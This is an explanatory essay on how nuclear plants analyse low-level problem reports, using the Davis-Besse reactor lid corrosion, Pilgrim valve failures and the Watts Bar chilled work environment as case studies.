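A chart can show that a problem is becoming more common but not why. For that, a plant needs a common-cause analysis, in which a team studies many reports together to find a cause they share. The IAEA describes one that began when a mechanic removed 12 packing rings from a cooling water pump and found that he had only eight new ones. The plant had 72 hours to return the equipment to service, and the job took 56 instead of the planned 48. The analysis went roughly as follows:

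1. **Gather similar reports.** Staff searched the trend codes for the previous three months. They found 12 earlier delays in returning equipment covered by the technical specifications, and 32 delays involving other equipment, all apparently because of missing parts.
2. **Reread them and separate different problems.** Of the 13 delays to equipment covered by the specifications, including the new one, five had happened because the job had grown.
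3. **Look for what the rest have in common.** In the other eight, supervisors had relied on the parts request form instead of checking that the parts were there.
4. **Check whether one person or group explains the pattern.** Six supervisors were involved in the eight delays, and most of the others had been involved in the 32 delays to less important equipment. One careless supervisor couldn't explain this.
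5. **Find out why so many people did the same thing.** The plant had cut its administrative staff and given supervisors their timekeeping, personnel logs and training schedules.
6. **Correct the shared cause.** The plant reduced the supervisors' paperwork and didn't discipline anyone.

Separate investigations of the 13 delays might each have led to a reminder to check the parts. The team's explanation would be stronger if it had also shown that supervisors checked parts more often before the staff cuts. The IAEA doesn't say whether the team looked into this, or whether the delays became less common afterward.

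Calvert Cliffs used a similar process, which it called collective significance analysis. A team of technical experts and experienced analysts, with a manager as sponsor, reviewed root cause reports, the plant's own assessments and criticism from outside bodies together. The Nuclear Energy Institute found the process especially good at identifying problems in the plant's culture.

A team that reads dozens of reports in search of a shared cause will usually find one, especially if it accepts something as vague as "inattention". As in a root cause evaluation, the team should look for evidence against the explanation it favors. Uesaka and Murakami expected that changes in equipment, organization and work would explain human errors early in decommissioning. When they classified the errors, the most common factor was missing or unclear standards, which they found in more than 30 cases.

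### Trends found and missed

The clearest example of a missed trend in the IAEA's 2005 report comes from a plant shut down for refueling. Operators meant to test train B of the system that injects emergency cooling water, but they were working in the cabinet for train A. When they noticed, they tried to undo their steps in reverse order, which set off the system's start signal. Restarting the reactor took about seven days longer than planned.

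In the previous six weeks, staff had tested the wrong system or component four times, put 11 valves or breakers in the wrong position, and failed to follow procedures 12 times. The plant had treated all 27 events as isolated. But the IAEA chose the case knowing how it ended, and it doesn't say how many tests and valve movements staff carried out in those weeks. Workers do far more of both during an outage, so the error rate may not have risen. The plant still had good reason to act on the 11 wrong positions, whether or not a control chart would have flagged them.

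At another plant, analysts had already used trending to identify supervision as a major weakness when workers set up new heaters to dry a radioactive filter. The heaters were ten times as powerful as the old ones, nobody had given the workers precise guidance, and an electric cable caught fire inside the reactor building. The analysts' finding was correct but too general to lead anyone to look at the filter.

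Trending can also fail because the earlier event isn't in the database. At an eastern European plant, a worker was checking indicator bulbs during a routine test when a whole train of a safety system switched off. The plant treated this as a minor maintenance job until an operator who had seen it happen spoke up at the morning meeting. The cause was a faulty connection between new and old electrical equipment. The same thing had happened a month before, but staff had recorded it only in a department's log. Even if both events had been in the database, two reports would hardly have been enough to flag a trend.

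Documented successes are harder to find. Palo Verde's managers named valve services, chemistry, training and flood evaluation as areas where trend reports had been useful, but the Nuclear Energy Institute doesn't say what the reports revealed. At one plant, events involving poor self-checking fell by half after new training and other measures, but the plant took these measures only after an operator had moved the wrong control rod.

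IAEA review teams found weaknesses in the reporting and analysis of low-level events on 70 percent of their plant visits between 2006 and 2010. The agency also acknowledges that some specialists would struggle to name a clear case in which they had prevented a significant event, so managers often see the work as "an act of faith". In Japan, where these programs are newer, Uesaka and Murakami write that the effects of trend analysis are not yet evident.

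### Do minor events predict major ones?

The case for trending usually starts with a pyramid that has a few serious events at the top, a larger number of moderate ones below, and thousands of minor events and near misses at the base. Small problems do outnumber large ones in most kinds of work, but that doesn't show that minor events lead to major ones, or that a plant can prevent accidents by having fewer minor events.

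The IAEA argues that significant events usually have the same causes as minor ones. This is plausible, since a worker who skips a check may open the wrong valve on a heating line today and on an emergency cooling line next year. But broad cause codes make such matches easy to find. If coders gave every event four of the IAEA's 17 cause families at random, any minor event would have about a 70 percent chance of sharing at least one family with a given accident (1 − 715/2,380). Investigators could therefore find hundreds of earlier reports with "the same cause" after almost any accident.

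Some minor events are also precursors of work accidents rather than nuclear accidents, and the IAEA warns that the two kinds of precursors differ. Work accidents usually arise from conditions in one work area, while nuclear accidents involve interactions among systems across the plant. Measures that protect workers can even conflict with measures that protect the reactor. Reducing minor injuries is worthwhile, but it may not make a reactor accident less likely.

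At Bruce Power, low-level reports rose from about 600 per reactor to about 3,500 over eight years, while events that the company had to report to the Canadian regulator fell steadily between 2005 and 2009. That is hard to reconcile with the simplest version of the claim, that more minor reports mean more serious trouble ahead. Bruce Power attributes the fall to workers reporting more problems and the company fixing more of them. That may well be right, but the company was changing other things too, and the figures include no comparison with plants that didn't increase their reporting. In any case, a rising count can be a good sign or a bad one, so it can't predict accidents by itself.

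The case for watching specific failures that repeat is stronger. Before the 1999 Paddington train crash in London, which killed 31 people, trains had passed the same signal at red eight times in six years. Those near misses involved the same defense that failed in the crash. The signal was one of the 22 with the worst records, so nobody could have predicted from the count where the crash would happen, but the list was short enough for the railway to check every signal on it.

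Researchers could use the same method to test whether trends at nuclear plants are useful. They could take old reports from many plants, identify which codes were rising at a given date, and see whether serious events involving the same equipment or task followed rising codes more often than steady ones. Someone who didn't know which plants later had trouble would have to assign the codes. No study of this kind appears to have been published.

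## Which serious problems were first treated as minor?

In March 2002, workers at Davis-Besse found a hole the size of a pineapple in the steel lid of the reactor vessel. Staff had been reporting its symptoms for years, and each time the plant had attributed them to a harmless cause. *Nuclear Regulation* (2004), a report by GAO, the audit agency of the US Congress, calls this the most serious safety issue at a US commercial plant since the Three Mile Island accident in 1979.

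### Boric acid on the lid

The cooling water at Davis-Besse contains boric acid, which helps control the nuclear reaction. When hot water leaks, it usually flashes to steam and leaves dry white crystals that do little harm. But if the acid stays wet and becomes concentrated, it can corrode the kind of steel used for the reactor's lid by inches a year. The lid, or head, was 6.63 inches thick, with a thin stainless steel lining.

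Sixty-nine vertical tubes, called nozzles, pass through the lid, and most of them hold control rod equipment. Boric acid could reach the top of the lid by dripping from the flanges, the bolted joints above it, or by coming through a crack in a nozzle. Flange leaks were common and mostly a nuisance, but a leak through a nozzle would mean that the reactor's own pressure boundary was leaking. Staff could look at the lid only through 18 small openings around its edge, so they had trouble seeing or cleaning the center.

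An inspection team from the NRC (2002) traced the reports that staff had filed about the lid. Its account gives the outcome of each one rather than its significance level:

| Outage | What staff saw | Explanation they accepted | What they did |
|---|---|---|---|
| September 1991 | Boric acid running down the lid | Leaking flanges | Repaired 15 of 21 leaking flanges; brushed and vacuumed the lid |
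| April 1996 | Patches of boric acid, one stained brown | Flange leaks in earlier years | Vacuumed, but left deposits near the center; judged corrosion minimal |
| May 1998 | An uneven, rust-brown layer near the center | "Old deposits" | Removed what they could; relied on the 1996 evaluation |
| April 2000 | Lava-like brown and red deposits over an inch thick | Leaking flanges | Repaired five flanges; washed the lid with hot water |

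The engineer who filed the 1996 report came close to identifying the problem. He pointed out that staff hadn't followed the plant's boric acid procedure at the previous outage. According to the first assessment of his report, the remaining deposits also made it hard to tell a leaking flange from a cracked nozzle. Managers agreed that nozzle cracking was "a significant issue" but thought it unlikely at the time.

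The remedy was to cut larger openings so that staff could inspect and clean the whole lid. The plant had considered this in 1990 and dropped it in 1992. An engineer requested the openings again in 1994, noting that only one other reactor of the same make, at Arkansas Nuclear One, still lacked them. This request became the corrective action for the 1996 report, but the plant kept postponing the work, mainly because of the cost, according to GAO. Working notes in the NRC's *Davis-Besse Lessons Learned Task Force Meeting* (2002) list the 1996 report as having been among the plant's ten oldest before staff resolved it.

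By 1998, leaking flanges, the usual explanation for the boric acid deposits, no longer fitted the facts. Staff had found no leaking flanges in 1996 and only one in 1998, yet the deposits had grown. Under the plant's own procedure, rust-colored boric acid was a sign of corrosion, but staff attributed the color to age.

In 2000 workers needed crowbars to break up the deposits. In a condition report, Siemaszko (2000), an engineer at the plant, included a reminder that the NRC wanted plants to inspect for cracked nozzles and that this required a clean lid. The response to the report still gave flange leakage as the apparent cause. This had some basis, because one flange had eroded badly enough to need machining. According to the response, workers had removed the deposits under the lid's insulation, and a later inspection noted no damage. But in the video made after the cleaning, the NRC team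 saw a thick brown and red layer still surrounding the center nozzles.

The cleaning had a high priority because staff had to finish the required work before the plant could move toward startup, but the plant did not seriously search for the source of the boric acid. The NRC's *Davis-Besse Reactor Vessel Head Degradation Lessons-Learned Task Force Report*, published in September 2002, found that the plant treated removing boric acid from the lid as decontamination rather than as work important to safety. A screening committee that asks only how soon a job must be done can give a condition report like the plant's a high priority and still miss the problem.

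### Rust on the coolers and filters

Signs of the leak also appeared elsewhere in the containment, the sealed building around the reactor. Its air coolers had seldom needed cleaning before 1998, but GAO counted 28 cleanings between late 1998 and May 2001.

At first, staff had a reasonable explanation for the boric acid fouling the coolers. In October 1998 they had altered the piping on some relief valves, which let leakage from the valves escape into the building. They reversed the change in May 1999 but had to clean the coolers again in June and July, and the boric acid was now rust-colored. They attributed the color to surface corrosion on the coolers and to the age of the acid. They later blamed flange leaks for the fouling, although earlier flange leaks had not required staff to clean the coolers.

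The filters on the radiation monitors, which sample the building's air, clogged too. Staff normally changed them once a month, but from May 1999 they had to change them every one to three weeks, and by November sometimes every day or two. The plant sent some of the yellowish-brown material from the filters to an outside laboratory. In November the laboratory identified iron oxide, probably from a very small steam leak, and said it didn't appear to come from general corrosion of bare metal in the building.

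This was strong evidence that leaking water was corroding steel somewhere. Staff went into the building several times but never found the source. They had also installed large air filters and moved the monitors' sampling points, which reduced the clogging but did not reveal its cause. That same month, at the request of the plant's owner, FirstEnergy, the NRC relaxed the rule that could force a shutdown within hours when monitors were out of service.

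FirstEnergy eventually made cleaning the coolers a routine maintenance job, so staff scheduled each cleaning instead of investigating why it was needed. Xcel later used the rusty filters from this case as the example for its "unexplained condition" keyword.

### What the NRC's inspectors saw

Two NRC resident inspectors worked at the plant full-time. A FirstEnergy official told GAO that during the 2000 outage he showed one of them a report with photographs of rust-colored boric acid on the lid. The inspector didn't remember this but had no reason to doubt it. He said the photographs wouldn't have worried him, because he didn't know what rust and boric acid might indicate and assumed FirstEnergy would take care of the lid before restarting. The second inspector said he read all such reports. He didn't recall this one, but thought the plan to clean the lid would have satisfied him.

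The inspectors' reaction shows that a second review can be weak when the reviewer relies on the first reviewer's explanation. The report described a familiar leak and a plan to deal with it. Staff were filing several hundred reports a month, so an inspector had little reason to spend more time on a leak that seemed to be under control.

The inspectors also knew that more cooling water was leaking from unidentified places. The rate had been about 0.06 gallons a minute or less before mid-1998, but after the relief valve problem ended, it settled at 0.15 to 0.25 gallons a minute. The NRC compared this with its limit of 1 gallon a minute and saw no urgent problem, although the rate was at least double the plant's normal rate.

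The leak rate alone would have been a poor warning, because it had varied for other reasons. The NRC team calculated that a nozzle leaking only 0.001 gallons a minute, a thousandth of the limit, would leave about 15 pounds of boric acid a year. Staff could hardly have detected such a leak from the plant's water measurements, but they could have seen the boric acid crystals on a clean lid.

### How the hole came to light

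The NRC prompted the inspection that exposed the hole, but it was looking for cracked nozzles. In early 2001, inspections at the Oconee plant in South Carolina found cracks running around several nozzles, which could have made a nozzle break off. The NRC asked similar plants to inspect theirs by the end of the year or justify waiting. FirstEnergy wanted to wait until spring. The agency drafted an order to shut the reactor down, then accepted a compromise that let it run until February 16, 2002. GAO later found that the NRC's process for this decision lacked credibility.

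After the plant was shut down, ultrasonic tests showed cracks through the walls of three nozzles. On March 5, workers began machining nozzle 3 to repair it, and the machine unexpectedly turned by 15 degrees. The nozzle had tilted against its neighbor because the steel that should have held it was gone. After staff removed the nozzle and washed off the boric acid, they saw a cavity five to seven inches long and four to five inches wide that reached the stainless steel lining.

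*Lessons-Learned from Davis-Besse Reactor Vessel Head Degradation*, a summary of the task force's findings, says workers found the cavity "by chance". The nozzle did tilt by chance, but workers were already cleaning the lid and might well have found the cavity anyway. They were far less likely to find it in 2000, when they left the center of the lid covered.

The lining was about a third of an inch thick and had bulged upward under water pressure it was not designed to hold. If it had burst, the reactor would have lost cooling water through the hole, and if the backup systems had also failed, the core would probably have melted. In 2004, the NRC made a preliminary estimate that the lid could have lasted another two to 13 months, but warned that the figures were uncertain.

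The corrosion had been under way for at least four years, according to the NRC team. Nearly six years had passed since the 1996 report, and almost three since the brown material first appeared on the filters.

### The valve at Pilgrim

Pilgrim, an Entergy plant in Massachusetts, had a simpler problem with one of its safety relief valves, which release steam from the reactor to lower the pressure. On February 9, 2013, after the plant had lost outside power, operators cooling down the reactor tried three times to open valve A, but it didn't open.

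The NRC's *Final Significance Determination for a White Finding and Notice of Violation* (2015) treats this as a significant condition adverse to quality that Entergy had failed to identify, evaluate or correct. The valve's failure may therefore never have been ranked to reflect what had happened.

On January 27, 2015, Pilgrim partly lost outside power again, and valve C failed to open. When Entergy reviewed the valves' history that March, it discovered that valve A had failed 25 months earlier. Entergy had installed valve C in October 2013, so a prompt investigation of valve A could have raised doubts about these valves before C went into service.

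The valves had passed high-pressure tests at an outside facility. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *When Safety Relief Valves Fail to Provide Safety or Relief* quotes the NRC's finding that valve C failed at reduced pressure, during a cooldown. Passing the high-pressure tests was weak evidence that the valves would work at low pressure. Valve A's failure in 2013 was better evidence of how they would behave, because it happened in the plant during the kind of event in which operators might need the valve.

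The NRC (2015) concluded that Entergy could have prevented the second failure by dealing with the first. It made the White finding final in September 2015, which moved Pilgrim into Column 4 of the Action Matrix. Entergy replaced all the valves with ones of a different design.

The V.C. Summer plant in South Carolina had repeated cracks in the fuel piping of its emergency diesel generators. Whether screeners made a mistake depends on how they ranked each crack and what they knew about the earlier ones.

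### Four kinds of error

The mistakes at Davis-Besse and Pilgrim fall into four kinds, and Davis-Besse made all of them:

| Error | How it works | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong mental model | People fit the evidence to a mistaken idea of how the equipment behaves | Staff believed that boric acid on a hot lid stayed dry and harmless |
| Reports judged singly | Each report gets its own innocent explanation, and nobody compares them | Staff explained the lid, coolers and filters separately |
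| Cause left unexamined | Staff treat the symptom or adopt a familiar cause without testing it | Pilgrim didn't find out why valve A had stuck |
| Fix never made | Staff know what to do but put it off | Davis-Besse postponed the larger openings for years |

Staff's mistaken understanding of the risks was a major cause of the damage at Davis-Besse because it made the other mistakes seem reasonable. They argued that boric acid could be left on the reactor lid because dry acid doesn't corrode steel much, a layer of it might even keep water away, and moderate flange leaks had never harmed the lid before. They also believed that nozzle cracks came with age and that Oconee, several years ahead of Davis-Besse, would have trouble first.

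In 1993 the industry and the NRC considered whether a leaking nozzle could badly corrode a reactor's lid, and decided that inspections would reveal the leak well before that. A year later, an engineer at Davis-Besse asked why the plant had no commitment to inspect the lid at every outage. Although the 1993 conclusion depended on inspections, plant engineering answered that they weren't necessary, because nobody had found a cracked nozzle in the United States.

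Earlier leaks at the plant should have made staff less confident that boric acid on the lid would cause little corrosion. In 1992, staff found a boric acid leak near a steam generator and left it for about a year because they expected little corrosion. An NRC inspector later recalled that the acid had eaten more than an inch into the metal. In 1998, acid from a leaking valve ate away some of the nuts that held the valve together, and the NRC cited the plant for a violation. Staff treated both leaks as problems with particular parts and didn't revise their view of acid on the lid.

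FirstEnergy later recognized that staff had judged the reports one at a time. Its *Confirmatory Action Letter Response* (2002), which contains its root cause report, lists "Recognizing the Need for Collective Significance Reviews" among the management issues. Ordinary trend charts might not have helped, because the deposits, the cooler cleanings and the clogged filters involved different equipment and could easily have had different codes, so somebody had to ask whether one leak could explain all three.

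A higher significance level would probably have helped most with the failure to examine the cause. A root cause team in 1998 would have had to explain why deposits were growing when the flanges had almost stopped leaking. The team might still have reached the wrong answer, since its members would probably have shared the usual beliefs about boric acid. But they would have had more time to notice the contradiction and more reason to look at the nozzles.

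The delayed fix was more a failure to act on a report with a known remedy than a ranking error. Still, larger openings might have saved the lid even if everyone had kept the same mistaken assumptions. On a clean lid, fresh crystals around a nozzle would have been hard to blame on old flange leaks, and the missing steel might also have been visible.

### Is this only hindsight?

People who know how an event turned out tend to overestimate how easily others could have predicted it. These cases were also chosen because they ended badly. Other plants surely filed reports about boric acid or stuck valves that never became serious problems, and those reports don't get their own investigations.

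At Davis-Besse, a screener who ranked the 1991 report low probably made a sensible decision with the evidence then available. Staff found 22 leaking flanges in 1990 and many more over the next few years, without finding serious damage to the vessel lid. GAO mentions only two US plants that had previously found significant corrosion on their vessel lids, both in 1987. Trained NRC inspectors also thought the signs were unimportant.

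Treating the later reports as minor is harder to excuse, because the evidence had changed. Suppose 500 reports describe boric acid on vessel lids and only one involves serious corrosion. If rust-colored deposits appear in 90 percent of serious cases and 5 percent of harmless ones, a report of rusty deposits has about a 3.5 percent chance of being the serious one, so a screener might reasonably expect a false alarm.

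Suppose that the deposits are also growing even though the flanges have stopped leaking, and that this happens in 80 percent of serious cases and 4 percent of harmless ones. If the two signs are independent, the chance that the problem is serious rises to about 42 percent. A third sign that is ten times as common in serious cases as in harmless ones, such as iron oxide on the air filters, would raise it to about 88 percent.

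| Evidence the screener considers | Chance that the lid is seriously corroded |
|---|---|
| Boric acid on the lid | 0.2% |
| Rust-colored deposits | 3.5% |
| Deposits growing without flange leaks | 42% |
| Iron oxide on the air filters | 88% |

These percentages are invented, and real signs are rarely independent. A rusting bracket could color the deposits and also shed particles into the air, so the true chance would be lower. But three signs that each look like a probable false alarm can together justify a shutdown inspection.

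It is fairer to judge a plant by the standards it had already accepted than by the outcome, and Davis-Besse did not meet its own. Its procedure required staff to remove boric acid from the lid and check for corrosion, and described what rust-colored deposits meant. The plant had the possibility of a leaking nozzle on record in 1996 and the laboratory's result by November 1999. This was enough to show that the usual explanation needed checking, without anyone having to foresee a hole in the lid.

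At Pilgrim, a safety valve stayed shut when operators tried to open it. This was recognizable as a failure at the time, without knowing that a second would follow two years later. The NRC judged that Entergy could have foreseen the second failure, so hindsight is an even weaker defense here.

GAO reported that the Davis-Besse shutdown and repairs had cost FirstEnergy about $640 million by March 2004. At a hypothetical cost of $5 million, cutting the access openings and cleaning the reactor lid properly would have been financially worthwhile if it had more than about a 1 in 130 chance of preventing that loss, even without counting the risk to the public. The same argument wouldn't justify investigating every leaking flange, because most minor defects couldn't lead to anything nearly as costly.

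Other reactors of the same make are partly comparable. By the end of November 2001, all of them were known to have cracked nozzles, but only Davis-Besse is known to have developed a hole like this. Arkansas Nuclear One was also late in cutting the larger openings, but is not known to have suffered the same damage. Cracked nozzles and poor access therefore did not make a hole inevitable, so a screener who knew about both could not have been sure of finding one.

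Researchers could test how much closer screening might have helped by removing the names and dates from the 1998 and 2000 reports and mixing them with similar reports from plants where nothing happened. Engineers who didn't recognize the case would rank the reports by seriousness. If they ranked the Davis-Besse reports no higher than the others, a more careful committee probably wouldn't have prevented the damage to the lid based on those reports. Cleaning and inspecting the lid, as the plant's procedure already required, would have been more likely to prevent it.

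## Do workers report what they see?

Staff at Davis-Besse filed reports about the boric acid, so the plant could rank them. When workers see a problem and don't report it, the screening committee can't rank it and analysts can't count it. Workers may keep quiet because they fear punishment or expect nobody to act.

The NRC's policy statement *Freedom of Employees in the Nuclear Industry To Raise Safety Concerns* (1996) describes a "safety-conscious work environment" as one in which employees feel free to raise concerns, both to their managers and to the NRC, without fear of retaliation. Workers who believe that a colleague suffered for raising a concern may keep their own to themselves, which the NRC calls a "chilling effect". This can happen even if the manager had a legitimate reason for disciplining the colleague.

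### A policy and a ban

The policy statement sets out what the NRC expects but is not binding. In it, the NRC encourages companies to offer workers more than one way to raise a concern. The usual ways are to tell a supervisor or file a condition report. Many companies also have an employee concerns program, an office that takes concerns from workers who don't want to go through their managers. Some commenters doubted that these programs improved safety culture, and the NRC left them optional.

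Other commenters objected that a draft passage on workers' duty to inform their employer might discourage people who feared retaliation from going to the NRC. The agency removed the passage, but it still expects workers normally to tell their employer before or when they contact the NRC.

10 CFR 50.7 prohibits licensees and their contractors from retaliating against workers for protected activities, such as giving the NRC information about alleged violations. The NRC can penalize the company, but a worker who wants a personal remedy has to go to the Department of Labor. The rule doesn't protect workers from discipline for legitimate reasons, so a case can depend on the employer's motive.

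The NRC can also send the company a chilling effect letter before it has proved retaliation against anyone. According to an NRC blog post republished by Kearney (2016), the letter is meant to ensure that the company encourages workers to raise concerns and that managers deal with those concerns promptly.

### Millstone, Salem and Hope Creek

The Nuclear Energy Institute included Millstone among its well-regarded plants in 2000, but four years earlier Millstone was notorious for how it treated workers who raised concerns. George Galatis, an engineer there, objected that the plant was moving all the fuel from a reactor into its storage pool sooner than the license allowed. He tried for years to get managers to act, then took the matter to the NRC in 1995. In October 1996, with all three reactors shut down, the NRC ordered the owner, Northeast Utilities, to draw up a plan for handling workers'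 safety concerns and to hire an independent organization to oversee it. Two of the reactors restarted, one in 1998 and the other in 1999.

The NRC reviewed the work environment at Salem and Hope Creek, neighboring plants in New Jersey, after receiving allegations. In January 2004 it told the owner, PSEG, that it had found no serious safety violations but doubted that managers were open to concerns, and it asked the company to make its own assessment. In *Watts Bar Lacks a Proper Safety Culture*, Lochbaum (2017) dates the safety culture problems he monitored to 1996–2000 at Millstone and 2004–2005 at Salem and Hope Creek.

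Galatis spoke up, but it's hard to know what his more cautious colleagues left out of their reports. The same is true at Salem and Hope Creek, because there is no record of the reports that workers didn't write.

### The unlogged event at Watts Bar

At Watts Bar, a Tennessee plant run by the Tennessee Valley Authority (TVA), investigators identified a specific event that workers had left out of the records. The NRC's *Tennessee Valley Authority* (2020), a letter proposing a fine, describes the event, which happened on November 11, 2015, as operators were heating up Unit 1 to restart it.

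The line that normally drains excess water from the reactor's cooling system was not operating. The group managing the outage wanted to continue with a backup line, although neither its staff nor the operators had the training or written procedures to do so safely. The shift manager told the operators to go ahead without checking that the backup line could handle the flow. The water level in the pressurizer, the tank that controls the reactor's pressure, then rose out of control, and operators departed from written procedures to stop it.

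Nobody recorded this properly in the control room log, and the NRC concluded that the unit supervisor had left it out willfully. An honest entry would have exposed the crew's own mistakes. In December the shift manager gave NRC investigators an incomplete and inaccurate account. Many operators said that senior managers expected them to prove that a scheduled operation was unsafe or against procedure before they could delay it.

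The NRC learned of the event in late November and began interviewing staff. On January 4, 2016, the TVA Office of the Inspector General received a complaint about a chilled and hostile environment in the operations department and passed information to the NRC. Workers also contacted TVA's employee concerns program that month.

In March the NRC sent TVA a chilling effect letter, *Chilled Work Environment for Raising and Addressing Safety Concerns* (2016). The agency had found no serious safety violations, but it concluded that operators feared retaliation and didn't feel managers were addressing their concerns. It gave TVA 30 days to produce a plan that covered an independent assessment, the possible spread of the problem to other departments, and the past performance of the corrective action and employee concerns programs.

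In its *Response to NRC Letter Concerning a Chilled Work Environment* (2016), TVA agreed that some operators at Watts Bar were afraid to raise concerns, and said two internal teams had already reached this conclusion. It changed the site's leadership and told staff that the control room had the final say over plant operations. TVA kept Watts Bar's managers off the team handling its response, but five of the six key members it listed were TVA employees, and the sixth was a retired NRC official.

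### What workers held back

In September 2016, NRC inspectors held 17 focus groups and 22 interviews with a total of 136 people at Watts Bar. According to the NRC's *Watts Bar Nuclear Plant* (2016), nearly all said they would raise a nuclear safety concern, but nearly half thought retaliation was possible.

Many workers were unwilling to raise concerns they considered unrelated to nuclear safety. Their examples included deficient procedures, long-standing equipment problems and work orders closed before the work was complete. All of these could affect nuclear safety, and they are the kind of minor problem that trending depends on. Workers can therefore truthfully say that they would report anything serious while many minor problems go unreported.

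Workers also described how others learned to keep quiet. Some believed that supervisors who regularly passed concerns to their superiors were ridiculed and got worse performance reviews. Managers sometimes gave a job to other employees or contractors who were less likely to object. Some departments had 6 to 16 managers in six years, and workers thought that managers who would soon move on preferred quick results to lasting repairs.

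The severity of the problem varied within the company. Operations staff at Sequoyah, another TVA plant, generally felt free to raise concerns when the TVA Office of the Inspector General interviewed them. Local managers may therefore have mattered more than company policy.

### The penalties that followed

Inspectors returned to Watts Bar that autumn. The NRC's *Watts Bar Nuclear Plant* (2017) describes a 2009 order, issued after similar trouble, that required TVA to review proposed disciplinary measures in advance, checking whether each one complied with the ban on retaliation and whether it might discourage other workers from speaking up. Lochbaum acknowledges in *Tennessee Valley Authority’s Nuclear Safety Culture Déjà vu* (2017) that TVA had written a procedure for these reviews. But Watts Bar did not carry out some of them between November 2014 and August 2016. TVA's reply to the chilling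 effect letter also contained inaccurate information that led the NRC to believe the company was complying with the order.

After mediation, the NRC issued a new order in July 2017 covering all three TVA nuclear plants. According to Occupational Health & Safety's *NRC Order Outlines TVA Corrective Actions* (2017), both sides agreed that the violation was significant, but the NRC imposed no fine because TVA had promised detailed improvements.

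The NRC, too, initially treated the missing log entries as minor, recording them in April 2016 as a non-cited violation, a category for less serious breaches. It reopened the case after a long investigation and in November 2020 proposed a fine of $903,471 for several violations connected with the startup. Delaying the startup for one day would probably have cost TVA more than that in lost electricity sales. The years of extra inspections and the change of managers probably also cost TVA more than the fine.

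The NRC (2020) also tried to punish TVA for retaliation, announcing a $606,942 fine over its treatment of two people who had raised concerns about a chilled work environment. A director had complained in 2018 that the two were harassing her. TVA investigated and put both on paid leave. One resigned, and TVA later dismissed the other.

In November 2021, an NRC licensing board rejected most of the case. According to Morgan Lewis' *NRC’s Atomic Safety and Licensing Board Dismisses Violations of NRC’s Anti-Retaliation Regulation* (2021), a law firm's account, the board reasoned that the ban covers measures that affect the terms of someone's employment, such as dismissal or demotion, but not an internal complaint, an investigation, or paid leave by itself. The NRC staff had argued for a broader test based on whether the employer's action would deter a reasonable worker from speaking up.

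The board left open whether the dismissal was retaliation, but it never held a hearing on the question. The NRC Atomic Safety and Licensing Board's *Order (Granting Joint Motion for Termination)* (2021) records that the staff withdrew all the violations and the fine five days after the ruling.

The board also held that a worker's action must concern safety "definitively and specifically" to qualify for protection. A report of a leak in an emergency cooling line should meet this test, but a complaint about a manager's attitude or a vague worry about a procedure may not. Plants also ask workers to report minor and uncertain problems, and the law may not protect some of those reports. The narrower reading has some justification, since managers need to be able to investigate a harassment complaint even when the accused has also raised safety concerns. But a long investigation can frighten colleagues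 even if it is legal.

### How to measure silence

Plants and the NRC judge the climate for raising concerns mainly by asking people, and the results depend heavily on the question. Watts Bar's short, regular surveys showed that high percentages of workers were willing to raise concerns, but not whether workers expected retaliation or thought anyone would solve the problem. Other surveys at the plant required details such as work unit, age range and gender. Workers confused the two kinds of survey, so they didn't regard either as anonymous.

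A panel at Watts Bar that monitored safety culture relied partly on these surveys. In November 2015, the month of the unlogged event, it rated the environment for raising concerns as a strength. The panel rated it acceptable in March 2016, just before the chilling effect letter, and again in May. NRC inspectors noted that panel members had no special training in judging safety culture.

In the 2016 interviews, nearly all workers were willing to raise nuclear safety concerns, but in a survey that year cited by Lochbaum, only 36 percent of maintenance workers felt free to report problems and concerns. The groups differed, but the difference in wording may also explain part of the gap, because someone can be willing to report a serious danger without feeling free to report everything.

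Interviewers can ask follow-up questions, which a survey doesn't allow. The NRC's *Problem Identification and Resolution (PI&R)* (2024), the procedure for a team inspection that the agency narrowed in 2026, tells inspectors to talk mostly to non-supervisors. Each focus group should include only people at the same level, so nobody has to speak in front of a boss. The suggested questions cover whether filing a report is worth the time and whether a supervisor has to approve the report.

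But one of the procedure's criteria for a healthy environment is easy to meet, because it requires only that workers appear willing to raise nuclear safety concerns through at least one of the available routes. Watts Bar could have met this criterion in September 2016, although the procedure separately lists a chilling effect letter as a bad sign.

Plants can also track the share of reports that workers file anonymously. Suppose a plant gets 980 signed reports and 20 anonymous ones a month. If fear cuts the signed reports to 580 while the anonymous ones stay at 20, the anonymous share rises from 2 percent to 3.3 percent. But a very low share is hard to interpret, because workers may trust their managers or may doubt that the form is anonymous.

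Allegations to the NRC are another indicator. Under the 2024 procedure, a sudden increase is a warning sign if it brings a site's total to, for example, at least twice the industry average. But each site has few allegations, so the totals vary a lot by chance. If the average were three a year and every site had the same underlying rate, about 8 percent of sites, or four or five of the country's 54 or so, would still have six or more in any given year.

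None of these measures shows by itself whether a fall in reports means better equipment or silence. A plant could find out for visible defects by sending independent engineers to look for them and then checking how many were already in the database. Suppose, with invented figures, that reports of leaks fall from 600 to 360 a year and that the engineers find 100 leaks on each survey:

| | Last year | This year, if equipment improved | This year, if workers went quiet |
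|---|---|---|---|
| Leaks that workers reported | 600 | 360 | 360 |
| Engineers' 100 leaks already in the database | 60 | 60 | 36 |
| Estimated total leaks | 1,000 | 600 | 1,000 |

To estimate the total, the plant divides the number of leaks workers reported by the share of the leaks found by engineers that workers had already reported. The estimate will be too low if the engineers and the workers both notice mainly the obvious leaks. NRC inspectors used a rougher version of this check at Watts Bar in 2016. Outside organizations kept finding deficiencies that the plant's staff had not reported, which was part of the inspectors' basis for concluding that the plant was weak at identifying problems.

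This works much less well for decisions. An engineer walking through the plant in December 2015 could have found a leaking valve, but could not have seen the loss of control over the water level a month earlier.

### When the program discourages reports

Workers may also stop filing because of what happened to their earlier reports. All the focus groups at Watts Bar said they could enter problems into the corrective action program, but most members thought it was ineffective at solving them. They complained about a lack of feedback, repeated delays, and reports being "closed to trend", or kept only for trend analysis. Closing a minor report this way may be sensible, but a worker who hears nothing back can't tell whether the report was considered or ignored.

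Feedback need not take much time. If coordinators at a plant with 9,000 reports a year spent five minutes explaining each decision to the person who filed the report, the work would take 750 hours, less than half of one person's working year. The explanations would help only if they were honest and the plant fixed enough of the problems to make filing worthwhile.

Reporting can also create work for the person who does it. In its 2024 procedure, the NRC warns that people may keep quiet if they are already overloaded and expect a report to add to their workload. When NCNR, the research reactor center in Maryland, rebuilt its program, it tried to avoid this by separating, whenever possible, the job of finding a problem from the job of fixing it.

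The center's staff had good reason to distrust the old program. According to NCNR, the program's failure had led them to see it as a paperwork exercise at best, and at worst as "a way for management to punish the workforce". People who believe this will be most reluctant to report their own mistakes, which often no one else knows about.

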